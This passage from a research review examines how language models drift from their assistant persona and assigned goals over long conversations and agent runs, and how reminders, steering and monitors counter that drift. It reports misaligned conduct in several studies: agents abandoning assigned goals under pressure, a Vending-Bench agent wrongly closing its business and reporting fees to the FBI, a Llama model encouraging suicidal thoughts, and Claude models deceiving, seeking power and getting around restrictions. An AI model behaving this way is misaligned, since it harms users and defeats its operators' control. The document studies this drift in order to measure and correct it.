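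The researchers then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns in each. When the user wanted help with coding or writing, the tested models stayed within their normal assistant range. When the user discussed emotional problems, or the nature and self-awareness of AI, they moved far towards the other end. This happened in all three tested models and with three different models playing the user.

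The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply well. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 messages into vectors and used them to predict this position. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or an explanation kept the models in their assistant character. Messages that revealed distress or pressed a model to describe its inner experience moved it away from that character.

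Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than its previous position. If every emotional message had pushed the model further from its previous position, the messages should have predicted the changes in position well. The numbers fit a process with no memory. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in position and fresh noise accounts for the rest. If the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.56, as they might when a conversation stays on one subject, the latest message explains about 10% of the variance in the change in position.

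The analysis does not rule out some influence from earlier turns, because the latest message depends on the conversation before it. A user who has spent ten turns describing a crisis and receiving sympathetic replies will write a different eleventh message from a user who has been debugging. An earlier shift in the model could therefore have prompted the user messages that kept it shifted. Sending the same message after different conversations would test this.

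A low position can be appropriate, since a distressed user may need a warmer reply than someone who asks for a checklist. To find out when a low position matters, Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then asked 440 harmful questions in each. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second question. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones.

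These conversations reached low positions through assigned roles rather than gradual drift, so they show what can happen there more than how often ordinary conversations lead to harm. Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually left its assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within their normal range prevented this.

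Sessions with a voice assistant for older adults' care also suggest that content matters. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* counted lapses from the assistant's intended function, boundaries or procedure in 449 sessions.

 

The study, from November 2026, found such lapses in 160 of the sessions. In sessions about physical wellness, they rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% about two thirds of the way through. In sessions about the user's past, the share never exceeded 6%. The 455 lapsed turns formed 214 unbroken episodes, averaging about two turns each. If one lapsed turn made the next more likely to lapse, the episodes should have lasted longer, although some may have ended only because the session did.

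### Long coding sessions

Coding kept models close to their assistant character in the 15-turn conversations, but real coding sessions can run to thousands of steps. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding agents from 29 volunteers. Software work made up 48 of them, and most of the others were research or manuscript writing. At chosen points, the researchers copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the rest of the session.

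A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that began by disclaiming personal preferences scored high, and one that simply chose Python and praised it scored 0. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text that matched the real session in length and number of turns. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

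Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations using one session with 9,643 steps. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted its size. Nearly all models showed no gap on questions with a factual answer, such as what the capital of France is.

For four models, the researchers also measured when the gap appeared. A step here is one message from the user or the assistant.

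| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Most of these values are uncertain by 0.3 to 0.5 in either direction, but the three models that drifted had clearly done so by step 25 and changed little over the next 1,475 steps. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 also showed a gap at the first checkpoint that shrank slightly towards the end.

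This stability could come partly from the method, because the models usually read a fixed amount of recent text and not the whole session. When they read the full history, the gap still changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end. The confidence interval (−0.17 to 0.18) excludes a large increase but not a modest one.

Shuffling the session or replacing it with an unrelated one changed the gap by less than 0.02, which suggests that the drift did not grow out of a particular early event. The models seem to respond to real working text in general, whatever its order or subject. But other models had written most of the text they were reading, so their own lapses had little chance to lead to further lapses. Ding and colleagues note that they have not tested all 23 models on sessions the models produced themselves. The long session in the main comparison did come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that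 model's gap was already 0.68 after one message.

Coding agents regularly summarise old context to make room, a step known as compaction. Compaction did not measurably reduce the drift, even though it removed the text that caused it: across 169 compactions, the gap fell by only 0.03 on average. In the long session, however, the researchers took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Some models had drifted within 25 steps of the start, so the researchers could have missed a brief return to normal.

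The size of the gap depends on the judge. The main judge's average for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165, but averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their consensus was 0.04. The ranking of models was more stable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 always ranked above Claude Sonnet 5. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

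The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.68 when measured against an empty context instead of filler. Much of the change from a fresh chat therefore seems to occur even when the earlier text is meaningless, as one would expect if a long context weakens the model's trained manner whatever that context contains.

A model can name a favourite language without having become worse at its job, and its answers to questions like "Who are you?" hardly changed. But when the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, compliance was lower after real sessions than after filler, by 53 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.5 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1's outputs were also typically seven to ten times as long, although its persona score had not changed. A stable score on one kind of behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that another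 has stayed the same.

The internal and visible measures can also give different results. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis after a long session. The model's internal position recovered as the steering grew stronger, but its persona score did not. This may help explain why coding seemed safe in one study and caused drift in the other, since the two studies measured different things.

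### A restoring force or no memory?

Drift that appears early and then stays level could result from two opposing forces, one pushing the model away from its original behaviour and one pulling it back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue for such a balance. At every turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those GPT-4.1 produced from the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

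In one task, the model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, the model played a customer of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models rather than continuing to grow. However, GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, so the measure misses any drift that both models share.

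To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t) + noise,

where D(t) is the divergence at turn t. A negative b means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The researchers interpret this as recovery and estimate the level at which the process settles as −a/b.

The trouble is that pure noise gives the same result. Suppose the divergence at every turn is a fixed value m plus fresh noise, D(t) = m + e(t), so that nothing carries over from one turn to the next. An unusually high value will still tend to come before a lower one, simply because the next draw is likely to be more ordinary. The change is e(t+1) − e(t). If the noise has variance s², the covariance between the change and the current level is −s², and the slope is

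b = −s²/s² = −1.

The variance of the change is 2s², so the correlation is −s²/(s · √2 · s), or −0.71, and the line explains half of the variance. The formula −a/b gives m, as if the process kept returning to an equilibrium there.

If a process really recovers over several turns, with a fraction φ of each deviation surviving to the next turn, the slope b is instead φ − 1. In the two-state chain from the beginning, where 79% of a difference survived each step, the slope would be −0.21. The slope is 0 in a long series if deviations persist forever, and −1 if they vanish at once.

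Dongre and colleagues found a slope of −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, and the line explained 49% of the variance. When they compared GPT-4.1 with itself, where little besides noise should separate the two sets of probabilities, the slope was −0.96 and the line again explained 49%. Pure noise would produce nearly the same results in both cases.

For Llama-3.1-8B the slope was −1.43, and with reminders it was −2.44. A slope of −2.44 would mean that every deviation returns at the next turn with the opposite sign and 1.44 times the size, so the process would never settle. That contradicts the researchers' assumption that deviations shrink. The small amount of data is a more likely explanation for the slope. Eight turns contain only seven changes, and all the rank correlations in the paper are values that seven data points can produce. With so few points, even a random walk, which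 has no level to return to, typically gives a negative slope.

The experiments are therefore evidence that divergence levels off within about eight turns, but not that the model recovers from deviations. We would expect a slope near −1 if each reply depended on the instruction and the latest message, with no carry-over from earlier deviations. Lu and colleagues concluded something close to this from very different data. Detecting recovery would require inserting one deviant reply and measuring how much of the added divergence remains one, two and three turns later.

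### When the instruction disappears

Sometimes an instruction disappears completely, rather than fading, because of a fault in the software around the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent named Paul that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks, the agent spoke of Paul as someone else and told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using to talk.

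The agent lost its persona because the software sent the persona only when a session began. On every later turn, the model received the full conversation history with a system prompt that no longer mentioned Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks gradually pushed the persona aside. But when the system prompt included the persona at every turn, the agent passed all 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

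A planned experiment then varied how often the software sent the persona and the number of checks. When the software sent the persona every time, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the persona only once, 37 of 40 failed: all ten with one check, all ten with three, seven of ten with seven, and all ten with 15. A gradual build-up should have produced few failures after one check and many after 15.

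The conversation itself could sustain the persona for a while after it was lost from the system prompt. When the last turn before the loss was a human exchange with many references to Paul's character, none of 20 sessions failed at the next message. All ten sessions failed when that turn was a single automatic check instead. The two kinds of turn differed in both content and sender, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Restoring the persona to the system prompt brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had lost the persona earlier in the same conversation.

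The agents usually reverted to their trained identity and introduced themselves as Claude. Ko and Geiping suggest that persona drift is related to how conversations between models end, because in both cases the models may settle into the character that training reinforced most. That fits Paul's case, but it can't explain all drift, since the models in Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations moved away from their trained character.

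The reversion was often invisible in ordinary conversation. When the user's message did not mention Paul by name, all ten agents without the persona replied normally, but said they were Claude when asked who they were. In other sessions, the user contradicted the confused agent, as in the original incident, and some agents then resumed an ordinary conversation. Of the 18 agents that seemed to recover this way, only one still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group. Fraile Navarro chose this way of classifying the answers after the raters disagreed about the original categories, but the original categories gave a similar result, with none of 18 against 15 of 17. The study covers one model and one software system.

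## Goal drift in agents that work for many steps

Paul was an agent, a model that software runs in a loop so it can act as well as talk. At each step, the model reads its context and chooses an action, such as running a program, sending an email or buying something. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Goal drift occurs when an agent departs, over many steps, from the goal its user or developer gave it.

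In an ordinary conversation, a model produces only text. An agent also changes files, accounts and inventory, and these changes remain after the text about them has left the context. It receives results it did not write, such as error messages and bank balances, and many agents keep notes or summaries that they reread at later steps. Any of these can correct an early deviation or preserve it.

### A failing test and a wrong note

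Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that reads dates with the day first, but its first version reads the month first. The agent runs a test that enters "03/04/2026" and expects 3 April. The function returns 4 March. The error message puts both dates into the context, so the model doesn't have to find the mistake by rereading its code. It swaps the day and month, and the finished function is the same as in a run without the mistake. If the test had used "05/05/2026", the wrong version would have passed.

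Suppose an agent orders boxes for a shop that sells ten a week. The supplier's price list gives a minimum order of 50, but the agent writes "minimum order: 500" in its notes. Each time it orders, it reads the note and buys enough boxes for nearly a year. The supplier accepts the orders, so no result contradicts the note. Once the price list has left the context, the agent has no evidence that the note is wrong. A perturbation that leaves the context early can fade out, as in the attention-window experiment, but a stored note re-enters the context each time the agent reads it.

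If each step has probability c of exposing an error, the error lasts 1/c steps on average, or five steps for c = 0.2 and 100 for c = 0.01. For goal drift, c is probably low. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as hard to detect in progress because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. A check at the end may find the drift only after the agent has done much of its work.

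Summaries can also remove the evidence an agent needs. According to OpenAI's September 2026 product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, summaries of long coding sessions can leave out why a fix failed. An agent that reads such a summary may try the same fix again. OpenAI's coding tool now lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context, so the original evidence remains available.

### A trading agent under pressure

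In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a fictional firm's portfolio, and its system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and can use tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks serve the assigned goal and others serve a competing one, such as maximising profit, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

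In one test, emails and news articles pressed the agent towards the competing goal for 30 steps, without ever directly instructing it to change. In another, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds and measured drift in two ways:

- Drift through action is the share of the budget that goes to the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.
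- Drift through inaction applies after a change of goal. It is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that the agent should have sold, minus the same share in an undisturbed run.

When the agents were under pressure, the results depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had action scores above 0.9, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to reduce emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager who wants profits may still have to answer angry stakeholders.

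The change of goal was harder for the models, even with the stricter prompt. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase, and GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 test runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and kept only a few that it should have sold. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no wrong stocks without added pressure, but it kept more of the old ones as the temporary phase grew longer.

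To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents imitate their own history. But an agent that imitates random strings cannot buy anything, so it gets the highest drift score even if it has not adopted the competing goal. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since most correlations were not statistically significant.

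Imitation would also explain why the agents resisted pressure well when their goal stayed the same. Their earlier purchases were correct, so copying them would keep the agents pursuing that goal. After a change of goal, copying purchases made for the old goal would work against the new one.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a still more explicit prompt, using ten seeds. Their score depends on the current portfolio. If the agent holds an amount A in the right stocks and M in the wrong ones, and has invested all its money, the score simplifies to

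drift = M/(A + M).

This score can return to zero, whereas Arike and colleagues' action score adds up purchases over the whole test. Suppose an agent buys only wrong stocks for five quarters, then sells them and buys only right ones until quarter 30. Counting the reinvested money, it has spent 35 quarterly budgets, five of them on wrong stocks. If the undisturbed run made no mistakes, the agent's action score is 0.14, even though it no longer holds any wrong stocks.

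GPT-4o mini drifted within 30 steps when its goal was profit and messages urged environmental action. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps, still under pressure, from a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally moved further towards the wrong goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal in full, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the prompt explicitly told it to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

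In another version, GPT-4o mini first pursued emission reduction as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps, then continued for ten steps after it should have switched to profit. The newer models again had ten steps to correct course. After the 16-step phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached zero drift. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did, while the other models consistently spent new money on the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

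In that case, the account preserves the deviation even though every new purchase is correct. Suppose the agent inherits $100 million in wrong stocks and invests another $10 million correctly each quarter. If prices don't change, the drift score after n quarters is

100/(100 + 10n),

which is 0.5 after ten quarters and does not reach 0.1 until the 90th. The deviation fades only by dilution, and a ten-step test cannot distinguish this slow fading from permanent drift. Selling the old stocks would remove it in one step.

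Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but was pressured to favour the most seriously ill. Drift here was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. After inheriting a drifted history from the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is simpler. The task also preserves less of the past, because the agent can reorder the whole queue at any step and patients leave it. Drift here also means treating sicker patients first, which many developers would prefer.

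These experiments are the closest test so far of whether a deviation persists in an agent. Since the newer models hardly drifted on their own, the inherited history must have caused most of the difference. A model can therefore continue a deviation that it would probably not have started.

But the inherited deviation was neither small nor early, since the models received at least 26 steps of history, along with a portfolio full of wrong stocks and messages praising the change of direction. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered most. The pressure test also used a single drifted history, so its ten seeds measure how much continuations of that history vary, but not how much the result depends on the history itself.

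The history also came from another model. An agent's own deviation might persist more strongly, because in the blackmail experiments, sentences that a model had generated at that point influenced it more than inserted ones. Menon and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own history by letting it pursue profit for 15 steps and then changing the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. A model's own history can outweigh its current instructions, although in this test the model was following its instructions when it produced that history.

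A short test of whether models obey the system prompt did not predict well which ones would inherit drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt at the start, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, but it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

Neither group ran the more direct experiment of replacing one early purchase in a model's own run with a wrong one, leaving out the pressure and praise, and comparing later purchases with those in an unaltered run.

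### One altered number in the model's own history

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a similar experiment, but with a count in place of a goal. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count of the records, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. It made no counting mistakes across 20 undisturbed runs, which totaled 8,000 steps.

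Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, at about step 100. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The error neither grew nor faded, because the model correctly added one to the wrong number each time. When Serval put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

Agents often insert retrieved documents or reminders before the current message, so Serval also tested the effect of added text. A block of irrelevant text before every record made the count fail in all 20 runs, and about 63% of the lines had a wrong count. The codes and sums were not measurably worse. The software removed each block from the history after one step, but the wrong counts stayed and affected later ones. Text meant to help also made the count fail, in all 20 runs when Serval listed the codes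 already seen and in six of eight when he repeated the rules.

In a shorter test with the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs made counting errors. No runs made errors when the exact count preceded every message, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length replaced the count. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, and four returned to it but later failed again. Only four recovered and stayed correct to the end.

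In these tests, the experimenter supplied the true count. A real agent would need a reliable source for it, such as a program that counts the records. The results also come from one small model that did not use reasoning. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, reasoning removed the influence of earlier errors.

### A delivery that has not arrived

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and tells a second agent to stock the machine. The first agent reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history and can store notes. Most runs lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens.

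Many failures began the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to stock the machine, but the goods would not arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting or checking again would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed after such an error. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The fee was evidence that the business was still open, but unlike the failing date test, it did not correct the mistake, because the agent interpreted it as theft from a closed business.

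The software repeatedly prompted the agent to continue its mission, but this had no effect. Those prompts contained nothing that contradicted the agent's belief that the business had closed, whereas Serval's reminder contained the correct number.

Some runs recovered late. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. Around message 1,081, it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to restock, and it began selling again. If the run had ended at message 1,000, the failure would have looked permanent.

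These accounts work backwards from failed runs, so they cannot show how often an agent misread a delivery date without lasting harm. Measuring the effect of the misreading would require restarting the same run just before it and comparing continuations with and without the error.

Backlund and Petersson also asked whether a full memory caused the failures. They intended to test each model five times, and the table gives the averages. One person who tried the task finished with $844.

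| Model | Final worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
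| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The correlation between the last two columns is only 0.167, which the researchers take as evidence that memory limits are not the cause. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, so its row may describe a single run.

Even the higher value would not show that a full memory causes failure, because a model that writes more per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and may also fail sooner. A separate test provides better evidence. In it, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, which is the opposite of what forgetting alone would have produced.

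### Very long runs in 2026

Newer agents can keep such a business going for longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Andon Labs, the company that created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent can pursue profit consistently and still bargain badly, so a low balance is not in itself a sign of drift.

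*AutoVend* (2026), another vending machine simulation, gives examples of both recovery and repetition in Kimi K3. In one run, the software rejected all 49 of the agent's restocking requests because the warehouse lacked the products. The agent ended the day and waited for a delivery, as the failing agents of 2025 should have done. In another run, it placed the same order for 21 products six times in 34 days. The last order included 80 units of a product that had not sold in that time, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it. The study does not report how common either behaviour is.

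Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) focuses on misconduct, reporting that several Claude models behaved deceptively, sought power, and found ways to justify this to themselves. An agent that deceives a supplier to make more money is still pursuing its assigned goal, so this is not goal drift in the sense used here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly reports that, in internal use, the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

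The developers also report better focus in long tasks. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, and that stored notes improved its play in a card game three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of both. Neither announcement includes a measure of how long a deviation lasts.

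### Has the goal changed, or only the accuracy?

An agent can perform worse late in a run without having changed its goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats goal drift and declining accuracy as separate problems, but a single final score combines them. In Serval's ledger, accuracy declined while the model kept trying to do the same task. The model had to flag records it had seen before, and its risk of a first mistake rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. In the later half, it missed 4% of records repeated after 5 or 40 steps and 25% of those repeated after 150.

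The trading simulation can sometimes distinguish an agent that favours the competing goal from one that is confused, because it shows which goal the agent's purchases serve. If half the available stocks serve each goal, an agent that buys at random scores about 0.5 on Menon and colleagues' drift measure. A score well above 0.5 means that the agent favours the competing goal, but a lower score could come from confusion. Arike and colleagues' action score is less informative, because an agent that leaves its money unspent also scores high.

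Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest test, which combined a change of goal with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the competing goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. These answers agree with what the agents bought and suggest that GPT-4o mini had lost the goal itself. Many of the newer models in Menon and colleagues' tests identified the right goal but did not sell their old stocks. The researchers count this as drift, but it looks more like poor execution.

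Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to measure the two kinds of failure separately in an agent that plays puzzle games. The software scores whether the agent abandons its plan or applies the right action to the wrong object. Removing the external store that held the plan raised abandonment from 0% to 100% in the two runs where the software could measure it, while wrong-object errors stayed at zero. Both results follow largely from the design. Without the store, the model could no longer see the plan the software scored it against, and the software prevented wrong-object errors in every version.

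Constraints that conflict with a model's values also help distinguish goal drift from a general loss of accuracy. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents that were told to obey a constraint in their system prompt while adding features to software. The agents were much more likely to break constraints that went against the model's values, and pressure and accumulated context also contributed to violations. If they had only become less accurate, they should have broken opposite constraints about equally often, provided both were equally hard to follow.

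## What keeps an inference-time control effective

Inference-time controls, such as system prompts, reminders and steering, shape a model's behaviour while it runs without changing its weights. Each is a deliberate perturbation, so its effect can fade, like that of a stray word, or persist, like that of a wrong number in an agent's notes. What a control needs to remain effective depends on when it acts.

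| When the control acts | Example | What has to be true for it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Once | A system prompt, or one exchange inserted into a session | The text stays in the context and keeps its influence, or the model's own replies carry the effect forward |
| At intervals | A reminder every few turns | Each effect outlasts the gap before the next reminder, and late reminders work as well as early ones |
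| At every token | Steering, or extra attention to the system prompt | The side effects don't build up |
| When a measurement leaves its normal range | Activation capping, or a reminder triggered by a monitor | The measurement tracks the behaviour, and correction still works once a deviation has begun |

### How often a control needs renewing

Suppose a control's effect shrinks by a tenth each turn. After n turns, 0.9^n of it remains, which reaches one half at

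n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6.

The effect falls to 53% of its initial strength after six turns and 48% after seven, so a developer has to renew it about every six turns to keep it above half strength. If it shrinks by only 1% per turn, one application keeps it above half strength for 68 turns.

Renewing a control may also add to what remains of its earlier effect. If a reminder adds the full intended strength every six turns, the total eventually varies between 1.1 and 2.1 times that strength.

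The calculation changes if the model's own text supports the behaviour. Suppose 90% of the effect carries over from one turn to the next, and the replies that show the behaviour add another 10%. The effect then stays constant, so one application can be enough. Brief steering towards a refusal seems to work this way. If the replies add only 5%, the effect still fades, but the developer can wait 13 turns before renewing it.

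An average loss of a tenth per turn can mean that the effect weakens slightly in every conversation, or that it disappears in one conversation out of ten each turn. If the losses are sudden, reminders every six turns leave the behaviour missing on 22% of turns. A monitor that detects each loss and restores the behaviour on the next turn leaves it missing on only 9%, with about half as many reminders. If the effect weakens gradually in every conversation, the monitor has little advantage over a fixed schedule, because it triggers at about the same time in all of them.

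### Reminders that wear off

Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 of simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. Divergence from GPT-4.1, averaged over all turns, fell by 6.5% to 11.8%, depending on the model. A judging model's scores improved more, for example from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5 for Llama-3.1-70B. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but sometimes rose again in later turns.

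An average over all turns can't show how long a reminder's effect lasts. In a ten-turn conversation, an average reduction of 7.5% could come from a 37% drop on the two reminder turns alone, or from an 11% drop on every turn from the fourth onwards. The results also varied more than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the rewriting task, the estimated long-run divergence of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although estimates from so few turns are rough.

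Leins and colleagues compared the timing and content of reminders in their 28-turn conversations with simulated students. Judging models scored each student's ADHD symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four turns. The short reminder was two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, and the full one repeated the whole persona description. For the tailored reminder, a separate model compared the student's recent symptoms with those in the first four turns and wrote a specific correction. The last column shows how much each reminder slowed the decline after the second measurement.

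| Reminder | Timing | Median number | Average final score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 7.6 | |
| Short | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | Triggered by a monitor | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full | Triggered by a monitor | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored | Triggered by a monitor | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

Average scores started between 26 and 28 in every group, so none of the reminders stopped the decline.

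The software deleted each reminder after one reply but kept the reply, so the experiment also tests whether one in-character reply keeps later replies in character. It mostly did not. On the fixed schedule, the full reminder came after the second, fourth and sixth measurements. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between measurements separated by a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 points between the others, although the drop of 5.2 includes a steep fall before the first reminder. The reminded students scored significantly higher than the unreminded ones at the third, fifth and seventh measurements, each of which included a reply written with a reminder, but not at the fourth or sixth. The final scores for the fixed schedules also overstate any lasting effect, because the last measurement came right after a reminder.

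Using a monitor to time reminders brought no overall advantage. Scores fell steeply from the start, and a change of about 4.3 points was enough to trigger a reminder, so the monitor intervened most of the times it could. It also checked only every four turns, which is too infrequent to catch a sudden loss early.

The tailored reminder did much better, but the model that wrote it worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. Part of the gain may therefore come from targeting those symptoms. Leins and colleagues also used tailored reminders only with the monitor, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reminder's content from the effect of the extra information used to write it.

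A reminder also has to outweigh what the model has already written. In Serval's ledger, a single reminder of the true count often failed to correct the model's own wrong numbers, or corrected them only temporarily. Only eight runs returned to the true count, so the relapse rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

### One inserted exchange

Ding and colleagues tested a control that acts only once in a long coding session. This control, called an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens appended to the session so far. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and another asks for a one-line command without any introduction. Each message is followed by a scripted assistant reply.

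Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 without the anchor and 2.91 with it, on a scale from 0 to 3 where a high score means the usual assistant manner. The researchers also inserted placebos, which were exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters such as unit conversions. These raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so roughly a quarter to just under half of the improvement was a general reset that any short, orderly exchange might produce.

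The anchor's effect on these scores did not measurably fade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave top-scoring answers to all five test questions after 20 further exchanges. In the larger test with Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor's lead over the unit-conversion placebo was 0.83 points immediately and 0.99 points about 100 messages later.

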